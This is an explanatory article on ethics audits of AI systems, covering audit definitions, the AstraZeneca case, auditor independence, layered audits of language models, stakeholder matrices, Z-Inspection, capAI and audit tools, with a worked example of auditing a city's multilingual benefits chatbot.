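# Ethics audits of AI systems: what they check and how transparency and accountability are measured

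## What is an ethics audit of an AI system?

In an ethics audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated ethical criteria and reports the findings. The criteria usually concern matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and often go further than the law. The system might rank patients for a transplant, screen job applicants or answer questions as a chatbot. Companies, consultants, regulators, journalists and academics all do what they call ethics audits, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "audit" in a law or policy may refer to an organisation's self-assessment or to a rigorous independent review with access to the data.

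Interest in such audits grew out of a gap between published principles and daily practice. When Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, more than 75 organisations had issued ethical guidelines for AI. Most of these guidelines were based on the same few ideas, such as avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being able to explain a decision. Yet software developers told interviewers that ethics mattered in principle but had little to do with the problems they worked on.

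### Definition and parts

The Oxford researchers Mökander and Floridi define "ethics-based auditing" as a structured process for comparing an entity's behaviour with relevant principles or norms (*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, 2021). The entity can be software, a person, a department or a whole company. The norms go beyond existing regulation, so a lawful system can still do badly in an audit.

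*Auditing AI* (Marquand House Collective, 2026), a book by eleven specialists in computing, law, policy, social science and journalism, defines an audit more broadly. It calls an audit "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards for an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). This covers both a vendor's claim about accuracy and a company's promise to be fair. Both definitions require a baseline to compare the system against, without which an auditor can only describe it.

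Every audit has an auditor, an audited organisation, a set of criteria, evidence and a report. A criterion must be specific enough for evidence to show whether the organisation meets it, and most published principles are too vague for this. The organisation's management remains responsible for the system throughout the audit. Mökander and colleagues describe the auditor's job as verifying the organisation's claims and ensuring that enough documentation exists to answer later questions from authorities or from people the system has assessed.

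### One audit from start to finish

Detailed accounts of real audits are scarce. One of the fullest is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), which covers an ethics audit of the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca in the last quarter of 2021. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for twelve months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

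Planning took much longer than the audit. The company spent over six months agreeing on its ethical principles, published them in November 2020, and needed another year to spread them through the business. Staff also wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete statements. Some of these are close to criteria an auditor can check, such as whether a team has documented its algorithms. For others, such as the promise to treat people "fairly and equitably", the auditor has to work out what would count as proof.

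AstraZeneca also had to decide which systems to cover. One manager objected that the team did no AI, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical methods. The company gave up on defining AI and listed examples instead. The rules did not cover a routine statistical test during data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial. Staff graded the systems within scope as low, medium or high risk. The company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects for close review. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone abused this, but an organisation that chooses its own sample can leave out its worst systems.

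The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. A professional services firm reviewed AstraZeneca's overall governance and then looked at selected projects in depth, using interviews and sample documents. The auditors preferred open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair, to yes-or-no checklists, and followed up on the answers. They did not inspect source code, datasets or model outputs, which puzzled some of the staff. "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" one of them said. The same employee could not tell the auditors about the training data for a system that an outside partner had trained, because AstraZeneca had no access to that data.

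The findings went to AstraZeneca's decision-makers. A non-disclosure agreement kept the auditor's name out of the study, and the researchers did not try to measure whether any AI system behaved better after the audit. A report for outsiders would need much more detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things such a report should state and justify: who the auditors are, what they covered, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how their work was reviewed. Most of the evaluation reports examined for that paper left out important information, including the auditors' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model.

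### What an audit is not

A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a test. TruthfulQA, for example, tests a language model with 817 questions on subjects from healthcare to politics and gives it a percentage score for truthfulness. The score alone doesn't show whether the model is truthful enough for a given job. It becomes audit evidence when someone sets a criterion, such as a minimum score for a model that gives medical advice, and checks the model against it.

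An impact assessment forecasts a system's effects, and the system's owner usually carries it out before use. In the French data protection authority's privacy impact assessment, for example, an organisation describes the context in which it will process personal data and analyses how well its procedures fit basic principles. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits by their outcome, holding that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail. AstraZeneca's exercise was a borderline case by that standard because its questions served mainly to start a discussion.

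In certification, a third party attests in a document that a product or organisation has met a fixed standard. An organic food label, for example, shows that an inspector has checked the producer against a federal standard and that the producer met it. An audit can provide the basis for a certificate, but an organisation can also audit itself for private purposes without issuing a certificate.

A legal compliance check uses a statute as its baseline. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the EU AI Act, an independent organisation called a notified body may examine the technical documentation of a facial recognition system to determine whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The system could pass and still violate its owner's published principles. The distinction between a compliance check and an ethics audit is less clear when a law requires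 an audit, as New York City's Local Law 144 does for automated hiring tools.

### Three roots

The oldest model for AI auditing is the financial audit, in which an accountant independent of management checks a company's records against rules, and the company has to hand the records over. AI auditing took its concern with independence and paper trails from this model. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have also studied how to check software against its specifications. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, calls auditing "an active process of making things auditable". Organisations produce records and procedures, such as AstraZeneca's compliance document, so that an auditor will have something to check.

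Business ethics audits applied the methods of financial auditing to companies' conduct. The company typically chooses and pays its auditor. Audits of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting are a similar practice today, and Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) treat them as a warning in *Outsider Oversight*. ESG covers topics from global warming to executive pay, and when nobody has defined what the auditor is checking, a certificate can approve existing practice without scrutinizing it. They consider "AI ethics" similarly ill-defined.

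AI auditing also has roots in social science. During the civil rights movement of the 1960s, researchers began to test whether employers and lenders were obeying new anti-discrimination laws. In the classic design, matched applicants of different races apply for the same job or loan, and the researchers compare the replies. They can do this without the employer's permission or access to its files. Auditors can test software in the same way, by changing one feature of the input and comparing the outputs. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces AI auditing as a field to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and others.

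An outside audit of this kind had happened decades earlier. American Airlines ran SABRE, a computer system that travel agents used to book seats, and rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They compiled data on the pattern, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the MIT Press book, quotes his testimony that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place". The Board eventually banned this "display bias". In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the MIT Press book, counts the rival airlines' work among the earliest known AI audits.

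### Who carries out the audit

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the usual classification of audits, which is based on the auditor's relationship to the audited organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation's own staff, such as an internal AI ethics team, examine its systems. In a second-party audit, a contractor hired by the organisation examines them. In a third-party audit, an independent auditor with no contract with the developer examines them.

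Other writers define third-party audits differently. Mökander and Floridi call AstraZeneca's auditor an independent third party, although the company commissioned the firm, which makes this a second-party audit. Raji and colleagues likewise count as a third party the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. They add that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. Because usage varies, readers who see "third-party audit" in a company's publicity may need to check who paid for the audit.

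Insiders can see records that outsiders cannot, and they can act before a system goes into use. But they may judge their own work too leniently or overlook some of the people the system affects. Raji and colleagues point out that a company that makes software for the police will attend to what police officers want, while the people who live where the police use it are not its customers and may want something else.

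In one third-party audit, Metaxa's research group built a dataset of abortion law across the United States, asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude many realistic questions, and compared thousands of answers with the law. Average accuracy was around 78%, ranging from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. The worst results were concentrated in the states with the most restrictions, where a wrong answer can do the most damage. The audit did not require the chatbot companies' consent, but auditors cannot tell from the answers alone why a model gets North Dakota's law wrong.

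### Governance, model and application audits

Audits also differ in what they look at. Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of audits for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Governance audits cover the company that develops the model, model audits cover the model before release, and application audits cover the products that other firms build on it.

Suppose a software firm uses another company's language model to summarise job applications for recruiters. A governance auditor reviews the model developer's procedures, management systems and division of responsibility. This audit might reveal problems that testing the model would not, such as that nobody recorded where the training text came from or that no manager is responsible for failures. A model auditor tests performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness. These tests might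 show that certain prompts make the model repeat personal details from its training data, which the developer might not know even if its records were complete.

The application auditor starts with the finished tool and checks whether its purpose is lawful, whether the model's developer allows that use, and how its summaries affect actual applicants. The auditor might find that the tool plays down candidates with career breaks, which hurts mothers in particular. A model auditor would probably miss this, because whether it amounts to unjust discrimination depends on the job, the country and how recruiters use the summaries. However, the application auditor doesn't see the training data that may have caused the pattern.

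Mökander and colleagues propose connecting the layers. Model auditors write down a model's limitations, and application auditors check that the builders of a product took them into account. Records of harm from products go back to the developer, and governance auditors check that the developer has a way to act on them. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for every developer of such models and use application audits more selectively. Auditors need the most access for governance audits.

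AstraZeneca's audit examined the governance layer almost entirely. Mökander and Floridi defend this choice on the grounds that process audits require less proprietary data and can improve systems that have not been built yet. They also concede that such audits are "fundamentally unable to produce verifiable claims" about the effects of self-learning systems over time.

### Dialogue or scrutiny

These choices reflect a disagreement about what an audit is for. Mökander and Floridi see it as a continuous dialogue. They think ethics offers "a playbook" rather than a set of answers, so the auditor's role is to ensure that the organisation has asked itself the right questions. Their observations at AstraZeneca partly support this view. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and the most productive sessions were those where auditors and in-house experts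 argued about how to measure a model's properties. However, one interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting people from its purpose.

Metaxa describes almost the reverse, with AI audits that typically proceed "from the outside in", without the company's consent, to hold it to account for what its system does. Diakopoulos makes the more modest claim that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability. Courts, regulators or citizens' groups then have to understand and use that information.

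The two camps differ most over what happens when an organisation dislikes an audit's findings. It can drop the subject in a private dialogue more easily than it can ignore published evidence, but outsiders often lack the access to explain what they have found. Scrutiny can also start a dialogue. Audits of a proposed US system for allocating donor kidneys measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race, and according to HASTAC the results forced a debate about who deserves the chance of a longer life.

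Mökander and Floridi do not claim that dialogue is enough. They list sixteen constraints on ethics-based auditing:

| Kind | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | No consensus on high-level principles; values that conflict; side effects that are hard to quantify; information that simplified explanations lose |
| Technical | Opaque systems; risks to data and privacy during the audit; fixed compliance steps that suit rapid software development badly; tests that may not predict behaviour in real use |
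| Economic and social | Unequal burdens on some sectors or groups; tension with incentives to innovate; adversarial behaviour; social change brought by AI itself, which makes it hard to decide when to audit; reinforcement of existing power |
| Organisational and institutional | Uncertainty about who audits whom; auditors without the necessary access or information; national jurisdictions facing global systems |

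They expect research to ease the technical constraints, but the conceptual ones will stay. Some definitions of fairness are incompatible, so an auditor can check whether a company has kept to the definition it chose but cannot prove that it chose well. The longer 2021 paper by Mökander and colleagues cites Volkswagen as an example of adversarial behaviour because it fitted its diesel cars with software that manipulated their exhaust gases during tests. Mökander and Floridi are closer to their critics on who audits whom than the talk of dialogue suggests, because they want governments to keep the power to impose sanctions and to authorise independent agencies to carry out the audits.

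## How is an audit fitted to a particular deployment?

Two audits of the same algorithm can look completely different if it is used for different purposes. The auditing consultancy ORCAA illustrated this in a 2023 note to the OECD with a risk score for type 2 diabetes, which a doctor can use to help a patient stay well but an employer can use as a pretext for not hiring them. An auditor examining the doctor's use would mainly ask whether the score is accurate and whether the doctor understands its limits. If an employer has the score, the auditor would first ask why, because an accurate score can do as much harm there as a poor one.

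### From principle to evidence

Fitting an audit to a deployment means working from a principle, such as fairness, to evidence about one system. A criterion states what the principle requires of that system. An indicator is a measurement or document used to assess whether the system meets the criterion, and a threshold is the value at which the auditor reports a problem.

Colorado worked through these steps in public. A 2021 state law protects consumers from unfair discrimination by insurers, particularly discrimination that results from algorithms and big data. The state's Division of Insurance then drafted rules for testing insurers' models, starting with life insurance. ORCAA assisted the Division, and *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article by ORCAA staff in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the draft.

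| Link | Colorado's draft rules | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Insurers must not discriminate unfairly | The legislature, which also lists the protected groups |
| Criterion | Similar applicants of different races get cover at similar rates and prices | The Division, after talks with stakeholders |
| Indicator | A regression of approvals and prices on race, allowing for policy type, death benefit, age, gender and tobacco use | The Division, on questions that need life insurance experts |
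| Threshold | A statistically significant difference of more than 5 percentage points | The Division |
| Evidence | Results of the insurer's own tests | The insurer |

Because the law names the groups, no insurer can leave one out. Deciding what makes two applicants "similar" was harder. A regression estimates the effect of race while holding other factors equal, so by including a factor, the auditor accepts it as a legitimate reason for treating applicants differently.

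For example, researchers at the US Federal Reserve allowed for applicants' credit scores when they compared mortgage refusal rates by race. Lenders would call this legitimate because the score measures creditworthiness. But mortgage payments have long counted towards the score, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and racist lending practices in past decades helped to create today's racial gap in home ownership. An auditor who allows for the credit score therefore leaves part of the effect of those practices out of the measured gap in refusal rates. The ORCAA staff treat the choice of what to allow for as a matter of ethics and policy, which a data scientist can't settle with mathematics.

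Thresholds also involve a choice. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for the California State Assembly, distinguishes absolute targets from relative ones and notes that both can change over time. Colorado's 5-point threshold is absolute. A rule requiring action from any company whose gender pay gap exceeds the industry average would be relative. Under that rule, a company in an industry with a wide gap could pass while paying women far less than men.

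### Matrices of people and concerns

For most deployments, no statute lists the people at risk, so the auditor has to identify them. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, said in a statement to the US Senate that her company's audits start with the question "For whom could this fail?" The company answers it with a table called the Ethical Matrix. O'Neil and Gunn introduced the matrix in a 2020 book chapter, adapting a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham.

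Each row of the matrix represents a group with a stake in the system, including the people who build and run it. If members of a group have different concerns, the auditor splits the row. In an audit of a facial recognition system, people with lighter and darker skin may need separate rows. The auditor then asks representatives of each group, in plain language, how the system could fail or benefit them, and uses their answers as the columns.

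The auditor colours each cell of the matrix by how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. Red marks a grave harm or a breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow marks a lesser concern, and green marks no concern. Suppose a payments company uses an algorithm to block suspicious transactions. A false alarm freezes a customer's account, which is a major problem for the customer and a moderate concern for the company. A missed fraud costs the company money, but honest customers are indifferent to it. The matrix shows whom each kind of error harms, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

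ORCAA's staff applied the matrix to Tessa, a chatbot meant to replace the US National Eating Disorders Association's human helpline. The association took Tessa down in May 2023 after users posted screenshots of harmful diet advice. The staff's sketch of the matrix has rows for ordinary visitors, visitors with eating disorders, the association, the chatbot's developer and practitioners who treat patients. Two cells are red, one for toxic advice to people with eating disorders and one for the association's loss of public trust. To address the toxic advice, the staff propose red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, and a regularly updated set of questions with correct answers to check that Tessa's ordinary advice is accurate.

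They argue that an audit of this kind could have prevented the failure, but they are judging in hindsight, and they imagined the stakeholders' concerns without interviewing anyone. Still, a separate row for visitors with eating disorders is an obvious choice for such a charity, and it leads directly to the test that was needed.

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) proposes a different matrix, which separates how well the algorithm does on a given metric from how much a poor result on that metric would threaten a particular interest of a particular group. The coloured cells combine these two questions. The paper lists thirteen metrics in five categories: bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access.

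One example is an imaginary program that grades students' essays. Whether students know what happens to their data is highly relevant to their interest in privacy, while bias in the grades has little relevance. Bias is highly relevant to their interest in non-discrimination, and openness about data has medium relevance because the developer might use students' essays to update the program, which could compound an existing bias. The auditor scores the program on each metric separately, then looks for highly relevant metrics with poor scores.

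Brown and colleagues want the two judgements to be independent so that different teams can make them and reuse the results. If a vendor sells the essay grader to an employer for testing job applicants, an auditor could keep some of the technical scores and reassess the relevance. But they concede that the potential for abuse and the infringement of legal rights "do not fit neatly" into the scheme, since nobody can score them without thinking about the people affected. They also call their proposal a sketch, and it lacks the standard scales that would let two auditors give the same score.

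### Scenario workshops

To use a matrix, the auditor has to imagine how a system will fail, which is difficult in a specialised field like radiology. Z-Inspection, a process for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, began when computer scientists tried to apply the EU's ethics guidelines to a real system. They could judge its technical properties but not the medicine or the ethical dilemmas, so they brought in other experts. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) describes how the process developed through assessments of four healthcare systems and one for environmental monitoring.

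The assessment process has three phases. In the set-up phase, the team establishes who asked for the assessment, how the results will be used and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. It also sets the scope and chooses the experts. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people, including specialists in the field, technical experts, lawyers, ethicists and a user representative. One assessment, of a system that scores the lungs of COVID-19 patients, involved more than 40 experts and identified over 50 issues, too many to consolidate by hand.

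The assess phase starts with workshops where the system's owners present it and answer questions. The team writes scenarios that describe who will use the system, what they expect of it and how it fits into their work. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how the system would affect people, even when they had no experience of its wider effects. The team therefore asks for precise claims and evidence for each one. Groups of experts then look for problems separately, so that they don't influence one another, and describe what they find in their own words.

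Next, the groups match these problems to the seven requirements in the EU guidelines: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness (with diversity and non-discrimination), societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. For the COVID-19 system, the experts found it hard to trace a severity score back to the X-ray. They filed this under transparency, and also under human oversight and safety because a radiologist who can't follow a score can't easily correct it.

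In the resolve phase, the team recommends ways to handle conflicts between values, such as accuracy and fairness. Disagreement is sometimes the most useful result. Experts assessing a tool to help dermatologists detect skin cancer held two defensible opinions about it, and the discussion led the owners to change the tool's main goal.

*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) assessed the diabetes score mentioned earlier, a Korean tool that breaks down a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes into the contributions of individual genes. The assessment combined Z-Inspection with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights. Three groups worked in parallel, one on ethics and law, one on medicine and one on technology.

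The tool's developers expect it to help doctors explain genetic risk to patients, but the medical group found that nobody had tested this in practice. The developers also hadn't specified who would use the tool, when in a patient's care, or for which decisions, and an auditor can't weigh its benefits against its burdens without this information. They had trained it on Korean and Japanese data, so the assessors asked for a warning when a patient falls outside that population. The technical group judged the tool not yet ready for clinical use. These criticisms are substantial, even though several of the assessors work at the same graduate school as the developers.

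*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) praises Z-Inspection for its "resistance to simplifications" and recommends it as preparation for legal compliance. This thoroughness takes time. Van Vledder, Vetter and colleagues report on a pilot with the Dutch province of Fryslân that ran from May 2022 to January 2023 and assessed one algorithm, which maps heathland from satellite images. The experts on Z-Inspection teams are unpaid, so a city with dozens of systems could hardly rely on them for all its audits. The process also produces issues and recommendations that someone else still has to turn into thresholds.

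### Questions for each stage of a system's life

*capAI*, a procedure from March 2022, is closer to a form that an organisation fills in. It was meant to help companies show that they met the EU AI Act, which was still a draft. It divides a system's life into design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and has 40 items to complete. Each item lists the supporting information and the person who must provide it: the top manager responsible for AI, the product owner, the project manager or the data scientist.

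For example, the top manager describes the values that guide AI development and names someone responsible for upholding them. The project manager then assesses the planned system against those values and sets performance criteria. The data scientist documents how the model performs on extreme values and protected attributes such as sex. Once the system is running, the product owner describes how users can complain. Of the 40 items, 31 come before the operation stage, because the most critical decisions come early.

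Every organisation answers the same questions, so only the answers are specific to the deployment. Three items cover whether the model meets "the established performance criteria" in training, in testing and in actual use. Checking all three is sensible, because a model can do well on test data and badly with real customers. But the organisation sets those criteria itself, so one with low standards can truthfully answer yes all three times. The completed protocol stays confidential, though the company can choose to publish a one-page scorecard for customers on the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

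### Asking the public what matters

For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) interviewed three auditors at a large accountancy firm. They collected questions from many frameworks for each client and struggled to decide which were relevant. Sewandono merged fourteen frameworks into a list of 245 questions under the EU's seven requirements, with some questions appearing more than once.

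To shorten the list, Sewandono borrowed a method from company sustainability reports. Before writing such a report, a company carries out a materiality assessment to decide which topics matter enough to include. In the Delft version, the auditor does this:

1. The auditor studies the client, the system and its purpose, and lists everyone with a stake in it.
2. The auditor chooses a perspective, such as the effect on the business, on society or on the environment.
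3. People who matter from that perspective rank the seven topics by importance.
4. The auditor decides how many of the top topics to keep and adapts their questions to the system.

Sewandono tried this on Public Eye, an Amsterdam system that uses cameras to count people at four busy places. The city did not take part, because it wanted a contract and the right to approve the findings. Sewandono relied on public documents and interviewed 20 people at one of the sites, five of them frequent visitors and fifteen occasional ones. Privacy and transparency were the top topics in both groups. As the auditor, Sewandono chose to cover three topics, judging that two would be too shallow and four too broad, and included fairness as the third.

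These three topics account for 76 of the 245 questions. The exercise dropped accountability, which was among the lowest-ranked topics, and its 43 questions. But the interviewer had to explain accountability more often than any other topic, and Sewandono suspects that people ranked it low because they understood it least. The exercise also dropped technical robustness, although the frequent visitors ranked it third. A survey of the people in front of the cameras is good evidence of what worries them, but they may not know what could go wrong. The trial ended with a list of questions, so it can't show whether asking them would have uncovered any problems.

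### An invented example: the benefits chatbot

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing, disability and child benefits. Most residents speak one language, and a large minority speaks another. The example and its figures are invented, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that a real New York City government chatbot wrongly told users that landlords could refuse tenants on rental assistance and that employers could take a cut of workers' tips.

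After talking to each group, an auditor might draw up this matrix:

| Group | Wrong answers | Personal data | Reaching a person | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-language residents | Yellow: may miss a payment, but can check elsewhere | Yellow: may reveal income | Yellow: fewer staff on the phones | Green: instant replies |
| Minority-language residents | Red: may lose a benefit, with few other sources to check | Yellow: may reveal income | Red: few caseworkers speak the language | Green: instant replies |
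| Residents with disabilities | Red: may lose income they depend on | Red: may reveal health details | Yellow: some find typing hard | Green: no need to travel |
| Caseworkers | Yellow: must repair the damage | Green: no new worry | Yellow: get only the hardest cases | Yellow: fear for their jobs |
| City benefits office | Yellow: appeals and lost trust | Red: a leak would break the law | Yellow: complaints | Green: lower costs |

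The red cells show where the audit most needs criteria. Six might be enough:

| Criterion | Indicator | Threshold | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers are correct | Wrong answers to 400 real questions in each language, marked by caseworkers | At most 10% in either language | City council, on the benefits office's advice |
| 2. The chatbot is about as reliable in both languages | Gap between the two error rates | At most 5 percentage points | City council, after hearing both groups |
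| 3. It doesn't tell eligible people that they can't claim | Such answers in 200 test cases | None | Benefits office and disability groups |
| 4. Residents can reach a caseworker in their own language | Test requests for a call | 9 in 10 answered within one working day | Benefits office and caseworkers |
| 5. The city does not keep health details | Search of the stored conversations | None after 30 days | Data protection officer, within the law |
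| 6. Staff correct errors that residents report | Time from report to correction | Five working days | Benefits office |

For the second criterion, the auditor draws 400 questions in each language, and caseworkers find 32 wrong answers in the main language (8%) and 76 in the minority language (19%). The gap is 11 percentage points, but another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is the square root of (0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) + (0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 400), or about 2.4 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to about 16 points.

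The whole interval lies above the 5-point limit, so the chatbot fails. If the council had set the limit at 10 points, the measured gap would still exceed it, but the true gap might not. With the same error rates but only 100 questions in each language, the interval would run from about 2 to 20 points, and the auditor could not be confident that the gap exceeded the 5-point limit.

The minority-language service clearly fails the first criterion. The main-language service passes with 8%, but its interval runs from about 5% to 11%, so the auditor should call it a narrow pass. On the third criterion, even if the auditor finds no such answers in 200 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

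The city might object that minority-language speakers ask harder questions, for instance about benefits for recent immigrants. To check, the auditor could translate one set of questions and ask the chatbot each of them in both languages. This would isolate the effect of language, but it would need a different formula because the answers would come in pairs. The council may still care more about errors in the answers to real questions, since losing a benefit harms a resident just as much when the question was hard. The credit-score example raised the same problem, and the auditor should report which comparison the audit used. Neither test would reveal the cause of a difference between the languages, which might be poor translation or a lack of official guidance in the minority language.

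### What changes for a hiring tool

If the city bought a tool to rank job applicants, the auditor could reuse the method but few of the criteria. Caseworkers can look up the correct answer to a benefits question, but nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so the auditor can't simply count the tool's errors.

Comparisons between groups would therefore replace the first two criteria. One indicator is the share of each group that reaches the shortlist, often expressed as an impact ratio and judged by the four-fifths rule. Another compares the scores of equally qualified men and women, which requires an argument about what counts as a qualification. The ORCAA staff suggest degrees and publications for an academic post, and strength and agility for logging. A gap between language groups might be legitimate if the job requires the main language but hard to defend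 otherwise.

The other criteria would change too. The auditor would check whether recruiters read the applications that the tool ranks low, rather than whether residents can reach a caseworker. If the tool rejects everyone below a certain score, Brown and colleagues, whose example is software that screens tenants, would ask how its owner chose and justified the cut-off, and would test how small changes to the cut-off affect different groups. Corrections would have to come before the city fills the post. A new criterion would require the city to tell applicants about the tool because, unlike chatbot users, they never see its output.

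### Scope and standards at AstraZeneca

A small city can list its chatbots, but a company with tens of thousands of staff may not know which AI systems it has. Mökander and Floridi studied an audit of AstraZeneca in which the auditors reviewed governance and selected projects but tested no models. They found that the main difficulties were familiar problems of corporate governance, such as setting the audit's scope and aligning standards between business areas.

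In the debate over scope, internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let some risks go unnoticed, while managers and statisticians expected a broad one to add bureaucracy to well-established methods. Mökander and Floridi see a trade-off between precision, ease of use and generality. AstraZeneca's list of examples was easy to use but too imprecise to produce an inventory of its systems.

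Common standards were hard to set because each business area ran its own affairs. The research and development staff built many of their own AI systems and had a central office to manage data. The commercial staff mostly used analytics software as a tool for other work, and their data management was spread across the organisation. Many researchers worked with patients' data and thought of risk as harm to patients, whereas commercial staff thought of it as financial or contractual. The company matched its controls to the level of risk, so two areas could apply the same rule and reach different results. At the time of the audit, parts of the company still hadn't heard of the document that set out the rules.

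Suppliers added another complication. If the rules were stricter for systems built in-house, Mökander and Floridi warn, teams might outsource their most sensitive projects.

Metrics were easier to find than agreement on scope and standards. Mökander and Floridi cite a published list of more than 20 fairness metrics, with a guide to choosing between them. A specialist can choose a metric for one project, but scope and standards need the agreement of departments that are used to deciding for themselves. This comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of choosing metrics, because the auditors tested no models and so never had to choose a fairness metric and defend the result to a manager whose system had failed. Mökander and Floridi also list measuring actual outcomes among the main difficulties.

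One suggestion is that a company use the same procedures everywhere to check compliance with laws and regulations, but let each business area adapt the open-ended questions about risk.

### Can the client narrow the scope?

Tailoring lets the client steer the audit away from problems. Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, says in a 2023 case study on the UK government's website that clients choose one or more of five risk areas: bias, privacy, efficacy, robustness and explainability. They can also choose the depth of the analysis. An employer with a biased hiring tool could order a rigorous audit of only the tool's robustness and truthfully announce that it had passed.

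Gradient Institute's *Audit / Assessment* lists services ranging from a "snapshot" of one to two weeks, based on interviews and documents, to a system audit of four to six weeks that examines performance measures. This range makes sense because a low-risk system may not justify six weeks of work. But someone told only that a company has had its AI assessed can't tell which service it bought.

Sewandono wants the auditor to decide what an audit covers, because a client could limit it to the system's known strengths, which Sewandono calls "ethics-washing." Letting the auditor decide helps, but the client still pays the auditor and can look for a more accommodating one next time.

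Tailored audits are also hard to compare. The auditors in the Delft study wanted to use one framework for every client so that their reports would be consistent. *Auditing of AI* (2024), an overview, found that the field did not yet have well-established standards.

Auditors usually combine a fixed core with local criteria. Most of the methods above have a fixed part, but it often constrains the audit less than it appears to. The Delft framework always starts from the same seven topics, yet the Amsterdam trial dropped four of them. *capAI* always uses the same 40 questions, but each organisation sets its own pass mark. Z-Inspection translates every finding into the same seven requirements, but Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the translation depends on the background of the person doing it. Two reports that each list five transparency problems may therefore not be comparable.

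Colorado's draft rules come closest to a common core. Every life insurer would have to run the same test, with the same permitted factors and threshold, and could not opt out. But the test is narrow, covering only race and ethnicity in decisions about who gets life insurance and at what price. Brown and colleagues likewise expect numerical ratings to suit narrow uses such as credit scoring and tenant screening. A core that applied to every AI system would probably have to be so general that it could set the questions but not the pass marks.

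For the benefits chatbot, a national regulator could require every city to publish its error rate in each language, using one definition of a wrong answer and a minimum sample of 400. This would prevent the worst form of narrowing, in which a city leaves the minority language out of its audit. Each city would add its own criteria, such as access to caseworkers. Comparisons would remain rough, because questions are harder to answer correctly in cities with complicated benefits. The regulator could also require each report to list the red cells that the auditor did not test and name the person who decided to leave them out.

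## What do the audit tools now in use check?

An auditor who has chosen criteria, such as a maximum error rate for a benefits chatbot, still has to collect evidence, and hundreds of tools can help. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) sorted these tools by the stage of the audit in which people use them. They counted anything that helps with an audit as a tool, from software to a printed checklist. An early version of the survey covers 390 tools, and Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the later total as 435.

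| Stage | Tools | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 45 | Find systems to audit and harms to look for | AI Incident Database |
| Standards | 194 | Choose the norms for the audit | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | 13 | Query a system through access its operator provides | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Data collection | 43 | Gather evidence without the operator's help | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
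| Performance analysis | 126 | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | AI Fairness 360 |
| Audit communication | 2 | Present results to a wider audience | Google's Facets |
| Advocacy | 14 | Organise action on the results | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The counts add up to 437, presumably because a few tools appear under two stages. About three quarters of the tools help auditors set standards or measure performance, and only two help them explain the results. In the early version, 75 of the 184 tools in the largest category were statements of principle rather than testable criteria, and only six were methods for setting standards together with the people affected.

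Ojewale and colleagues also interviewed 35 practitioners, who often adapted existing tools or built their own. Lack of access to data was one of their most frequent complaints. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," said an auditor at a civil society group. The survey of tools ended in September 2023 and relied on searches in English, so it misses newer tools and probably many from outside the West.

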